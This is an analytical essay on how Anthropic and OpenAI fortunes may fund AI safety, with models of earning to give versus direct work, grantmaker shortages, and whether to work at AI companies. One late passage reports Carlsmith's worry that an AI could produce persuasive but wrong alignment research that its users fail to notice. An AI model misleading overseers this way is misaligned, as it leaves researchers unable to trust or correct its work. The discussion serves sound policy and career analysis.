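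Estimates of the stake's value differ a lot. In October 2026, Olson estimated it at about $130 billion, which implies that OpenAI is worth $500 billion. Five months earlier, *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) had used a valuation of $850 billion, which makes the stake worth about $220 billion. Olson's figure was probably out of date.

Moskovitz and Tuna, Coefficient Giving's main donors, invested early in Anthropic. A spokesperson told The New York Times that they had moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally. They haven't disclosed which nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell whether it plans to fund AI safety. This money is more firmly committed to charity than the money the founders have pledged, because Moskovitz and Tuna can no longer decide to keep it.

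### Where does the estimate of $37 billion a year come from?

A May 2026 blog post by Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, did much to shape expectations about AI philanthropy. She added up three sources of money, totalling about $370 billion, and assumed that donors would like to spend 10 per cent of it a year. That gives $37 billion, about 6 per cent of the roughly $600 billion Americans give to charity each year.

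For the founders, she multiplied a $900 billion valuation by a 13 per cent stake and the 80 per cent pledge, and rounded the result down to $90 billion. For staff, she started with someone else's estimate that they had $20–40 billion in donor-advised funds when Anthropic was worth $350 billion. Scaling that to a $900 billion valuation gives $51–103 billion, so the $60 billion she used is near the bottom of the range.

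Newer figures change the parts more than the total:

| Source of money | Ransohoff, May 2026 | Later figure | Who can still redirect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | $220 billion | $130 billion (Olson) | The foundation, within its charitable purpose |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | $90 billion | $112 billion (Pollard) | The founders, who can also keep it |
| Anthropic staff donations and match | $60 billion | About $55 billion (from Anthropic's 20 per cent) | Staff, who can keep whatever they haven't donated |
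| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Not yet announced | About $55 billion | Anthropic |
| Total | $370 billion | About $352 billion | |

If OpenAI is still worth $850 billion, the newer total is about $442 billion and 10 per cent of it is $44 billion.

The yearly figure depends heavily on the assumed payout rate of 10 per cent. Ransohoff chose it because foundations pay out 5 to 9 per cent of their assets a year on average and donor-advised funds pay out 20 to 25 per cent. But the OpenAI Foundation holds 60 per cent of her total. If it paid out 5 per cent and everyone else 10 per cent, her $37 billion would fall to $26 billion. Her higher estimate, around $100 billion a year, assumes that both companies double in value and worried donors raise their spending to 15 per cent.

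Pollard describes the estimate as "at least $37 billion", but Ransohoff herself said it could be too high, because the companies could run into trouble, as FTX did, their listings could be delayed, or donors could spend more cautiously. She also called it "target" spending, meaning what donors would like to spend if they found enough good projects. Coefficient Giving, which has been hiring grantmakers for a decade, spends about $1 billion a year, so the new donors would need the equivalent of 37 more such organisations to spend that much.

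### How much of it might reach AI safety?

Ransohoff's estimate covers every cause. A rough figure for AI safety alone comes from four inputs:

Yearly flow = pledged value × share honoured × share for AI safety ÷ years of spending

The founders' pledge and the staff donations together come to about $170 billion at the offer price. The other inputs are partly guesswork, but there are some useful comparisons. In the 2020 EA Survey, 14 per cent of the donations to named causes went to AI and the long-term future. Coefficient Giving's AI safety donations in 2025 were about 40 per cent of the $1 billion a year it gives. At Ransohoff's rate of 10 per cent a year, giving the money away would take ten years, while Good Ventures planned in 2015 to spend most of its money over 30 to 40 years.

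| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledged value | $85 billion (share price halves) | $170 billion | $170 billion |
| Share honoured | 25% | 50% | 90% |
| Share for AI safety | 5% | 15% | 40% |
| Years of spending | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| **Yearly flow to AI safety** | **$27 million** | **$640 million** | **$6.1 billion** |

Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, the field's two largest funders, together gave about $469 million in 2025. The low case would add 6 per cent to that total, the middle case would more than double it, and the high case would multiply it by 14.

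The two extremes are unlikely because every input would have to go the same way. Changing one input at a time from the middle case gives a narrower range, about $210 million to $1.7 billion a year. Both ends of that range come from changing the portion that goes to AI safety, so the donors' choice of causes matters more here than the share price. Halving the share price only reduces the middle case to $320 million.

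The calculation leaves out investment returns. If the unspent money earned 5 per cent a year after inflation, the middle case would pay out about $1 billion a year for 20 years. The calculation also leaves out the OpenAI Foundation and the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which have given outsiders little basis for guessing how much they will spend on AI safety outside the two companies. Each 1 per cent of a $130 billion stake that the OpenAI Foundation spent on such work over 20 years would add $65 million a year.

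Giving in 2027, the first year, could be far below the annual average in any of these cases, because the lock-up will still apply to many staff and the founders have not provided a timetable.

### Could the share price ruin the plans?

Anthropic's founders and staff own shares in the same company, and OpenAI's value depends on many of the same hopes about AI. A crash would therefore shrink all these fortunes at once, as happened to effective altruism's two largest fortunes in 2022. If Anthropic lost 80 per cent of its value, as Todd warned FTX might, the founders' pledge would fall from $112 billion to about $22 billion. That would still be more than twice the $8 billion that Coefficient Giving has directed to all causes since 2014.

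The end of the lock-up could push the price down too. Michael Kramer, a fund manager and MarketWatch columnist, counts about 15.5 billion shares that insiders will eventually be free to sell, including some that Anthropic has yet to issue. Nobody knows how many they will sell, and other investors may already have allowed for the sales, since they can read the lock-up schedule too.

Nonprofits funded by Anthropic staff face less risk of clawbacks than those funded by FTX did. Jeff Kaufman told Transformer that even if the whole AI industry collapsed, nobody would claw back donations that staff had made from shares they earned legitimately. Nonprofits could still lose future donations they were expecting.

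### Do new billionaires give quickly?

Many rich people don't honour their pledges to give money away. David Callahan, who edits the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people tend towards "modest giving or inaction" early on because they are busy. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". It may therefore be generous to assume that the founders will honour half of their pledge within 20 years.

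Moskovitz and Tuna are an encouraging exception. They began giving while Moskovitz was still building his second company. Coefficient Giving has directed $8 billion since 2014, most of it theirs, which is already more than Todd thought in 2015 that it might give away in total.

Soskis expects Anthropic's founders to act faster than earlier billionaires did because of the "extreme peril" and the promise that people see in AI. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, a donor-advised fund provider that works with Anthropic, said people in AI were already giving, though he has a business interest in encouraging them. Callahan thinks the founders will eventually keep their promises, partly because they can do little else with so much money.

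Much of this money may arrive too late to help with AI safety. In the middle case, half of it arrives after the first ten years. Someone who expects AI systems to escape human control within five years should count only about a quarter of the total, or about $3.2 billion.

### What else will the donors support?

Many charities hope for a share of this money. Peter Singer called it a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected considerably more money for that kind of work. GiveDirectly has stockpiled mobile phones so it can send cash to many more poor households. Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on wild animal welfare, also expects more support for animal causes.

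The founders don't all have the same priorities either. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the listing that at least one of them would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children. But two founders, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, have signed the Giving What We Can pledge, so effective altruist causes are likely to receive some money.

Some of the money will go to politics. By March 2026, Anthropic employees had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians, including supporters of AI safety laws. Such donations may well reduce AI risk, but they won't pay for researchers at nonprofits. They must also come from the donors' own cash, since donor-advised funds can't give to political candidates.

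Some AI safety organisations refuse some of these donations. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It has turned down other donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, accepts money from large AI companies. Transformer thought Anthropic's staff were unlikely to give much to groups that want to stop or slow AI development, such as PauseAI and MIRI, so these groups may never have to decide whether to accept such money. Transformer itself is funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, and its publisher refuses donations from staff at leading AI companies.

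## Does the new money make working worth more than giving?

If fortunes made at AI companies start to reach AI safety nonprofits, each extra dollar will probably do less good, and people who can use the money well will become more valuable. In February 2026, an organiser of a university effective altruism group argued on the EA Forum that this made it a great time to move into direct work. The organiser predicted that earning to give would lose value and planned to tell students to expect many more direct jobs by the time they graduated. The organiser thought new organisations were especially useful because they could absorb large donations later, and people who joined early would have the experience to fill senior posts once donors could pay for them.

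In the trader example, the indifference amount starts at $100,000 a year and the trader donates $150,000. Under the earlier production function, the indifference amount rises in proportion to the money available per researcher, so taking the job becomes the better choice once money per researcher has grown by more than half.

In the middle case for AI company donations, new giving adds $640 million a year to the $469 million that the two largest funders gave in 2025. If the number of researchers stays the same, the indifference amount rises to about $236,000 and the trader should switch to direct work. In the low case it reaches only $106,000, so the trader should keep donating. But training programmes are producing far more researchers than they used to. If the number of capable researchers grows by half, the indifference amount in the middle case is about $158,000, which makes the two options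 almost equal.

Funding for AI safety was already growing before Anthropic's listing. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser (2026) expected Coefficient Giving to move around $1 billion of Good Ventures' money into AI grants this year. Manifund counted $409 million for AI safety in 2025, though the two figures may not cover the same work. If the growth is close to that large, the case for direct work doesn't depend entirely on what Anthropic's founders do.

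As Todd argued during the last boom, extra money adds the most value to the work of founders, managers and grantmakers, and less to that of junior researchers who need supervision.

### Does money given earlier go further?

In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025), Jeff Kaufman drew a different lesson from the same expected money. He imagined a charity that will get $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year, and a donor with $200,000 who could give it all now or half each year. The second $100,000 would add 9 per cent to the charity's funding this year but only 1 per cent next year, so Kaufman would give it now.

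Kaufman also knew from running his own wastewater programme that expanding takes time. Early money can pay for the managers and systems an organisation needs before it can use a much larger gift. He regretted not giving more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began funding it.

Kaufman and his wife had given away half their income since 2014. Kaufman writes in *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (2026) that they drew on savings in 2025 to give 81 per cent, or about $143,000. By then he also wanted to give sooner because he thought AI would probably either go very badly, making long-term savings mostly useless, or go so well that his family wouldn't need them. Savings would matter much only if AI turned out not to be a big deal, which he thought increasingly unlikely.

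He had enough money to risk being wrong. The couple would have about $1 million left after paying off their house, and their net worth had risen 18 per cent that year despite the donations. Few people early in their careers are in that position.

A small extension of Kaufman's example shows when giving now, saving or changing jobs works best. Suppose each doubling of a charity's budget does 100 points of good. This fits a guess in the February post that doubling a cause's funding might halve the value of an extra dollar. Other donors give $1 million this year. The trader can either donate $150,000 a year or do research that adds 13.8 points this year, as much as a $100,000 donation would. The research adds the same amount next year, however much others donate, because in the production function one more researcher raises progress by a fixed proportion.

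| Plan | Others give $10 million next year | Others give $1 million next year | Others give $500,000 next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donate $150,000 each year | 22.3 | 40.3 | 58.0 |
| Donate $300,000 this year, using savings | 37.9 | 37.9 | 37.9 |
| Save this year, donate $300,000 next year | 4.3 | 37.9 | 67.8 |
| Donate this year, take the job next year | 33.9 | 33.9 | 33.9 |
| Take the job in both years | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |

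If the big donations arrive, the best plan is to make next year's donation early. A trader without $150,000 in savings should donate this year and take the job next year. The job's advantage also grows over time, because each further year of work adds 13.8 points and each further donation adds only 2.1. If other donors' giving stays the same, the trader should donate every year. Saving is best only if other donors cut back, and a 5 per cent return on the savings doesn't change the best option in any column.

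Suppose the trader has to decide now whether to take the job next year, and thinks others will give either $10 million or $1 million. Taking the job is better on average if the chance of the larger sum exceeds about 36 per cent. But if the nonprofit will keep the offer open, the trader does better to wait and see how much others give.

Kaufman's argument supports giving early, but not staying in a lucrative job for years. When he first made it, a prediction market forecast that Anthropic would list in June 2027. The company listed seven months sooner. Many of its staff can sell most of their shares from next spring, so a donor who wants to give before they do has only a few months left. Kaufman also wrote that he saw many projects that mainly needed dedicated people, and that he would be excited for others to switch to direct work.

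Some people would rather save their money and give it later. A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* thought the movement should have listened to Phil Trammell, who argues for investing money until a more important time. Much of the FTX money might then have survived the crash. But another commenter pointed out that unspent grants were the easiest for FTX's bankruptcy estate to recover. The better reason to save is that AI safety might lose a major funder again, as in the last column of the table. However, someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years has little time to wait for that to happen.

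### Why can't donors just spend more?

Someone has to find and check a project before a careful donor will fund it. In March 2026, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker spent about 20 minutes estimating how many people worldwide did this for AI safety, and arrived at the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time workers.

According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), its technical safety team increased its grants from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The team's headcount also roughly tripled, and one of its members thought each dollar still did about as much good. If a lack of money or good projects had been holding the team back, extra staff would have had less effect. But the extra staff don't explain all of the growth. The team also advertised for proposals on specific research topics and simplified its approvals, and more capable AI models made experiments more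 useful.

Muehlhauser, who was recruiting for Coefficient Giving, wrote that a new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, and might direct more than $100 million. If the organisation hired one fewer grantmaker, that money would usually stay in an account for another year. When strong candidates turned down an offer, there was often no one to replace them, and Coefficient Giving had extended its application deadline because too few people applied.

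A grantmaker who moves $30 million adds value mainly by getting it out sooner, since the money would probably still go out later without them. Suppose a year's delay makes the money 10 per cent less useful, after counting investment returns. Avoiding the delay is then worth $3 million, or 20 times the trader's donation. Ignoring the grantmaker's salary, the two options break even if the delay reduces the money's usefulness by only 0.5 per cent. Someone who accepts Kaufman's view of timing should therefore think a good grantmaker does far more good than the trader.

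However, the field needs few of these people. If each grantmaker handles $30 million a year, 21 more could handle the extra $640 million a year in the middle case. Even the high case would require only about 200.

It's also unclear who can get the jobs. Julian Hazell, then a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, said the field needed relatively senior people with perhaps six or more years of experience. Muehlhauser disagreed and named four colleagues he had hired during or soon after university, but he added that Coefficient Giving could take only so many early-career people before it needed more managers. Another commenter noted that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford.

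#### If money is plentiful, why do good groups lack it?

One commenter on Muehlhauser's post, who had sometimes chosen grants for SFF, said Palisade, Apollo Research, METR, MATS and Tarbell could each use another $10 million. SFF hires people for a month or two to give away millions of dollars, mostly using common sense. The commenter couldn't see how SFF's approach could work well while Coefficient Giving needed more full-time grantmakers and these groups still had room for funding.

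Muehlhauser wouldn't discuss particular groups but gave four reasons why a good one might lack money:

- It wants money from several funders, and donors other than Coefficient Giving are scarcer.
- It could use more money well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's bar.
- It has only recently found a use for more money, and Coefficient Giving can't reassess every grantee every few months.
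- It is waiting for a grantmaker to look at its request.

Three of these four reasons strengthen the case for donating. A trader who already knows one of these groups well can fill its funding gap without waiting for Coefficient Giving to hire anyone. So the shortage of grantmakers makes a large foundation's money less useful, but increases the value of donations from people who can find good projects themselves. Filling all five gaps would take $50 million, or donations from more than 330 traders.

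Muehlhauser also said that most of his team's new staff time would go into planning and starting projects, which SFF mostly doesn't do. His team looks for important work that nobody is doing, finds a founder and helps them start. This takes many more staff hours per dollar than answering applications, which partly explains why a funder can be short of staff while known groups are short of money.

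### What would let the field absorb more?

Coefficient Giving has to choose between expanding existing grantees and creating new ones, because both take up grantmakers' time. It has found that new organisations take much more work at first but can use more money later. Its first grant to the programme that became MATS was $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project for some Stanford students. A donor with less than a foundation's budget can fund a project at that stage.

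The letter warned in March that Coefficient Giving, the funder with the most money in the field, might not increase its AI donations dramatically in 2026, because it would rather prepare for growth in 2027 and 2028. In early 2025, Coefficient Giving had also named both funding and talent as main bottlenecks in technical safety research, so it evidently thought money still mattered.

Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* warns that money will arrive faster than anyone can absorb it. Ransohoff went further and predicted that donors would leave it unspent if there weren't enough compelling projects. *The third wave of philanthropy needs a new marketplace* disputes that prediction but agrees that philanthropy needs many more people to allocate money and build projects. Other causes may be able to absorb much more. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall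 to Work* argues that donors could spend $50 billion a year effectively, for example on vaccines for diseases that affect the poorest people. Donors who can't find a good AI safety project may therefore support global health instead of waiting.

The simplest proposal for spending more without lowering standards is to hire grantmakers and pay them more. Coefficient Giving loses some recruits to AI companies, where safety staff can earn millions of dollars a year, and is considering more competitive pay. It expects other safety groups to do the same. Higher pay would use up some of the new money.

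Another proposal is to pay for results instead of choosing people in advance. The Ansari XPRIZE offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a crewed craft to space twice within two weeks, and 26 teams spent more than $100 million trying to win it. Donors can also promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, as governments and the Gates Foundation did with $1.5 billion for pneumonia vaccines. Both methods need a target that judges can check. They could work for a tool that detects a specified fault in a model, but not for finding out which faults matter.

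Other proposals include standard grants with quick decisions, modelled on the startup programme Y Combinator, and more regrantors like the Future Fund's. Both save time on each application. But the Future Fund's regrantors had used less than a third of their money by June 2022, so adding regrantors doesn't guarantee that they will find enough to fund.

*Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, a July 2026 post about global health, says that people who give thousands of dollars a year needn't change much, but those who give millions should probably help charities prepare for next year's money. The trader's donations fall between these amounts and could pay for something like a nonprofit's first finance director.

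### Which work might AI company money avoid?

The calculations so far assume that all AI safety work draws on one pool of money. But Anthropic's staff and founders may not want to fund campaigns to pause AI development or investigations of their own company. Even well-meaning donors will find it hard to judge such work fairly while they own billions of dollars in AI shares.

A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* worried more about how other people would react to these donors. Writers might avoid defending a pause for fear of annoying a potential funder. Grantmakers might stop recommending pause campaigns to any of their clients, in case those with AI shares objected. Critics could also portray nonprofits that took the money as lobbyists for Anthropic's shareholders.

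The commenter suggested that nonprofits disclose how much they receive from people with large stakes in AI, and that many cap it as a share of their budgets. The commenter also suggested that the most sensitive groups refuse major gifts from these donors, as METR already does. Other donors could give those groups several years of funding in advance, or agree to terms that make it harder to punish a group by not renewing its grant.

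An independent donor could therefore be valuable even if the rest of the field is well funded. If a donation to a watchdog group used to do as much good as one to the average group, and new money halves the value of an extra dollar elsewhere but doesn't reach the watchdog, then a donation to the watchdog now does twice as much good as one to the average group, though no more than it did before. This advantage could shrink if funders without AI shares moved money to the watchdog once AI company donors had taken over funding their other grantees.

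This argument applies only to donors who think such work is worthwhile. For them, the shortage of money also affects which job to choose, because a campaign that can't pay its existing staff can't easily hire the trader.

Political work has a similar gap. Anthropic matches its employees' gifts only to ordinary charities, which can do only a limited amount of lobbying. Advocacy groups that lobby more freely can't offer donors a tax deduction, so they tend to attract less money. US law also caps direct gifts to a candidate for Congress at $7,000 per donor for a primary and general election together, so the trader can give a candidate as much as a billionaire can. The billionaire can still spend unlimited sums through independent groups, however.

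### What if people switch and the money doesn't come?

A commenter on an April 2026 post about Anthropic guessed that FTX's money may have led hundreds of people to make career changes that were hard to reverse, and advised against basing such a decision on an Anthropic listing.

Anthropic has since gone public, which removes one uncertainty, but its founders and staff may still keep the proceeds. Two donor advisers described in Fortune (2026) a wide gap between what rich people intend to give and what they give. Pollard found that nonprofits weren't counting on an immediate windfall.

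The trader's numbers show how large the loss from a mistake could be. The comparison below starts from the 2025 level of funding and uses the middle case for the new money.

| | The middle-case money arrives | No new money arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Only the trader switches | Gains $86,000 a year | Loses $50,000 a year |
| The number of researchers grows by half | Gains $8,000 a year | Loses $83,000 a year |

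If only the trader responds to the news, a 50 per cent chance of the money arriving is enough to make switching a good bet. If many other people respond too, they use up most of the gain and make the loss larger, so the trader would need to be about 92 per cent sure that the money will arrive. Advice given to thousands of readers is more likely to lead to the second outcome. People who can start organisations or supervise others are less exposed to this risk, because they help the field use more researchers.

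In the table, the loss is the same every year, but someone who can easily return to a well-paid job can limit it. Good Ventures' growing budget makes the worst outcome less likely than in 2022, but it also makes the field even more dependent on one couple's fortune.

### Can donors buy the research from AI instead?

The shortage of people matters less if AI agents can do the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46 per cent of their two-to-four-hour research tasks (measured by how long a person would take) without human help, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

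OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000 a year, four times the $150,000 salary in the trader example. The trader's annual donation would cover about three months of the median researcher's AI use.

This could make money scarce again. The earlier example field had 50 researchers and $10 million of other money. If all 50 used as much AI as OpenAI's median researcher, the bill would be $30 million a year. Even the version with $40 million would have only $10 million left for everything else.

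The effect of AI agents on the trader's choice depends on whether they replace researchers or make them more productive. If they replace researchers, money can buy more of the research, so progress responds more to funding. Raising the elasticity *a* in the production function from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers the dollar value of a researcher by a third, which reduces the trader's indifference amount from $100,000 to about $67,000. Money per researcher would then have to grow by 125 per cent, instead of 50 per cent, before the trader should switch. If agents instead make every researcher more productive by the same percentage, the indifference amount doesn't change. In the extreme case where an agent could do the trader's whole job for $200,000 a year, no nonprofit should give up more than that to get the trader's work.

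*There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, a post by someone at Apollo Research, calls for projects that could each spend $100 million or more on computing or AI services, and for funders to allocate $1–50 billion a year across the field over the next two to three years. Another forum writer estimated that donors had about 30 times more money than AI safety organisations could use, and thought paying AI to do safety work was one of only two ways to spend almost unlimited sums.

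How soon AI can take over safety work will vary by task. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* expects AI to do much of the technical work on testing and monitoring models before it can help much with working out which threats matter. It also notes that some safety methods need large-scale training runs. Those depend on a company's willingness to give up computing power, and neither a donation nor an AI agent can supply that willingness. A safety researcher inside the company might have a better chance of persuading it.

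Joe Carlsmith, who left Coefficient Giving in 2025, is more cautious about conceptual research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he argues that people are good at judging ordinary experiments but much worse at judging abstract arguments. An AI could produce many persuasive papers about how to control a superintelligent system, and its users might not notice which were wrong. This resembles Todd's worry about paying researchers who don't share a donor's aims. He does think automated experiments could help a lot with automating the rest of alignment research.

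OpenAI's figures fit this pattern, since its agents did best at watching training runs, where mistakes are fairly easy to spot. OpenAI sells agents, though, and its researchers chose which tasks to hand over. At a success rate of 46 per cent, people still have to find the failures and do those tasks another way. But the rate doubled in seven months, so spending three years training for routine technical work looks risky.

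David Demitri Africa thinks safety groups should stop hiring mainly for work that AI will soon do, and instead look for people who can build tools for AI agents or direct them well, including people with management experience. If he is right, money for AI labour makes those people more valuable, because each can put much more of it to use. A newcomer who can only carry out well-defined tasks might do more good by earning a salary elsewhere and paying for the agents. But unless a nonprofit runs open models on its own machines, much of that money will go to the AI companies, so donations meant to reduce AI risks will also help pay for AI development.

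## Is a job at an AI company earning to give or direct work?

Many people who worry about AI risk work for the companies that build advanced AI. A safety researcher at Anthropic or OpenAI does direct work, but may also own enough shares to become a large donor. An engineer at the same company may be there mainly to earn money to donate, while building the technology that worries them. 80,000 Hours' definition of earning to give covers only jobs that the person believes are morally neutral or positive. The engineer's job therefore qualifies only if the engineer thinks speeding up AI does no harm overall.

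### What is such a job worth?

The value of the job has four parts:

Value = safety work + donations + influence on the company − harm from faster AI development

One can add up the effects of a job at an AI company by expressing each in terms of dollars donated to AI safety and counting only what the person adds compared with whoever would otherwise have the job.

The harm is the hardest part to estimate. One way is to estimate how much sooner dangerous AI arrives because of the person's work, then multiply that by the value of an extra year to prepare. Suppose an engineer who makes models more capable brings dangerous AI forward by a ten-thousandth of a year, or about 53 minutes, for each year of work. The engineer then does $100,000 of harm a year if an extra year of preparation is worth $1 billion in donations, or $1 million if it's worth $10 billion.

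The example below uses invented figures to compare three employees. The safety researcher earns $600,000 and donates a tenth, the engineer earns $1 million and donates half, and the operations employee earns $300,000 and donates a tenth. The researcher and the operations employee each speed up AI a tenth as much as the engineer.

| Yearly value | Safety researcher | Capabilities engineer | Operations employee |
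|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work | $400,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Donations | $60,000 | $500,000 | $30,000 |
| Influence | $60,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Total before harm | $520,000 | $520,000 | $35,000 |
| **Net value if an extra year is worth $1 billion** | $510,000 | $420,000 | $25,000 |
| **Net value if an extra year is worth $10 billion** | $420,000 | −$480,000 | −$65,000 |

The researcher and the engineer do equal good before subtracting the harm, so the job that does less harm is better. The engineer's job becomes harmful overall once an extra year is worth more than $5.2 billion. The threshold for the operations employee's job is lower, at $3.5 billion, because that job does little good to offset even a small harm. A one-to-one company match would raise the engineer's worst result from −$480,000 to $20,000.

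The two largest AI safety funders gave about $469 million in 2025. Someone who thinks an extra year would do about as much good as another year of those grants should approve of the engineer's job. But if they think AI could kill everyone, and that more time would make this noticeably less likely, they should probably value the year at far more than $5.2 billion.

In 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), an anonymous adviser argues that one more person makes almost no difference to the speed of AI progress. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more would have increased their number by only 1/6,000. The engineer in the example contributes an even smaller fraction, but the job can still be harmful because a tiny share of an enormous harm can be large.

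A better objection is that faster progress might not be harmful. If developers hold back now while the supply of computing power keeps growing, progress could come more suddenly later, when the systems are more dangerous. An unusually careful company might also keep a reckless one from taking the lead. In either case, the last part of the formula could be zero or a benefit.

Safety research can speed up AI too. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, was developed to make models behave as people want, but it also made them more useful and arguably sped up the whole field. If the researcher's work sped up AI as much as the engineer's, their work would have the same net value.

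The engineer could also reply that somebody else would do the job anyway, as MacAskill once argued in defence of morally controversial careers. If that were true, taking the job would add no harm, and the engineer could still donate. 80,000 Hours doesn't find this convincing. A job offer is evidence that the applicant would do the work better than the runner-up, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that AI companies are short of talent, so an extra person probably helps them get more done.

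### What does 80,000 Hours advise?

The charity's verdict on working at a leading AI company is "it's complicated". It published its review in June 2023 and revised it substantially in August 2024. Koehler (2024) announced the revision in a forum post, explaining that events over the previous year had made the charity more concerned about these jobs.

80,000 Hours thinks some jobs at AI companies in safety research, governance and information security are probably among the best anywhere for people who suit them. Staff have access to better models, more computing power and more information than outsiders do. 80,000 Hours also thinks protecting a powerful model from theft probably helps, regardless of how responsible the company is.

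The charity recommends avoiding most other jobs, including capabilities research, sales, human resources and operations, unless the applicant trusts the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome about them being a force for good". That rules out the engineer and probably the operations employee, though the charity makes a partial exception for operations staff who help a safety team work with the rest of the company. It also thinks that training larger models speeds up AI more than adapting finished ones for particular uses, so two engineers on the same pay may do very different amounts of harm.

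The charity advises people who take these jobs to be ready to quit, to keep savings and friends outside the company, and to notice if their role changes. It has heard of companies suggesting other jobs to people who had applied for safety roles.

80,000 Hours has a connection to Anthropic, one of the companies it assesses. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded 80,000 Hours' largest funder, Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. She owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours discloses the marriage and the shares in a footnote.

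80,000 Hours has since become more enthusiastic about what employees can do with their influence. Its 2026 guide, *What should you do next?*, tells staff at AI companies that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". One of its three examples is a group of OpenAI employees who raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained some commitments. The other two are people who left OpenAI. Jade Leung became chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. Much of the influence people gain by working at an AI company may therefore come after they leave.

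### Can donations justify a harmful job?

80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* advises people, by default, to refuse a career that directly causes significant harm, even if their donations seem to outweigh it. The work may violate other people's rights. It may also damage the person's character and the reputation of their movement, which are easy to overlook when weighing the harm against the good. People tend to overestimate the good they will do, especially when they personally profit from the harm, and there is often a less harmful job that is nearly as good.

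The charity's main example is someone in finance who earns $200,000 and donates $50,000 to buy malaria nets. By its estimates, the work costs other Americans between $42,000 and $70,000 a year, and the donation does as much good as giving $4 million to randomly chosen Americans. The benefits are therefore more than 50 times the harm.

That ratio is so high mainly because the donation goes to people much poorer than those the job harms, so a dollar counts for 80 times as much when it buys malaria nets. An engineer who donates to AI safety gets no such multiplier, because the work and the donation affect the same risk. Without the multiplier, the finance worker's $50,000 would only roughly cancel out the harm.

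80,000 Hours suggests that a harmful job may be acceptable if the benefits are about 100 times the harm, or perhaps only two to five times if the harm is a side effect. It also asks whether the people affected have consented. In the more favourable case above, the engineer's benefits are 5.2 times the harm, which is a side effect. But the public hasn't agreed to the risk, so by the charity's checklist the job is "probably best not to do".

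The engineer can fairly reply that the same people benefit from the donation. If the job and the donation together lower everyone's chance of dying, nobody is worse off on balance. But this argument depends on the engineer's own estimate of the harm, and the engineer gets to keep $500,000 a year before tax if that estimate is low enough to justify staying.

### Who left in 2026, and who stayed?

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he argued that the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, though he didn't call it fake. He also argued that private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to build such dangerous technology.

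Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns general abilities from enormous amounts of data. 80,000 Hours already advised most people against that kind of job, so his departure is weak evidence on whether safety researchers should leave. He also told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but that he expected the race to force it to do so later.

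Joe Benton's case is more relevant to safety researchers, because he was one at Anthropic until late August. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety. He thought governments wouldn't find the political will to slow AI down while only the companies could see how fast it was advancing. He was moving to the independent evaluator METR to help change that. He still wanted to do direct work, but thought he could do more of it outside Anthropic.

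In October, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He argued that safety teams weren't slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the goal of releasing the next model. He accepted that there were "real reasons to continue", such as access to information and resources. Bengio also wants to recruit safety-focused staff to LawZero, a nonprofit he founded that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He said Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

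Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He said Anthropic was trying its best, but had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe and was "not clearly on track" to find one.

Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic from Coefficient Giving in late 2025 even though he favoured restraining AI development. He thought that helping to write the specification for how Claude models should behave might be the most useful thing he could do, though he stressed that he was uncertain. Karnofsky has argued that many other developers don't want to slow down and would be delighted if Anthropic did so, because they would have a better chance of winning and could recruit its staff.

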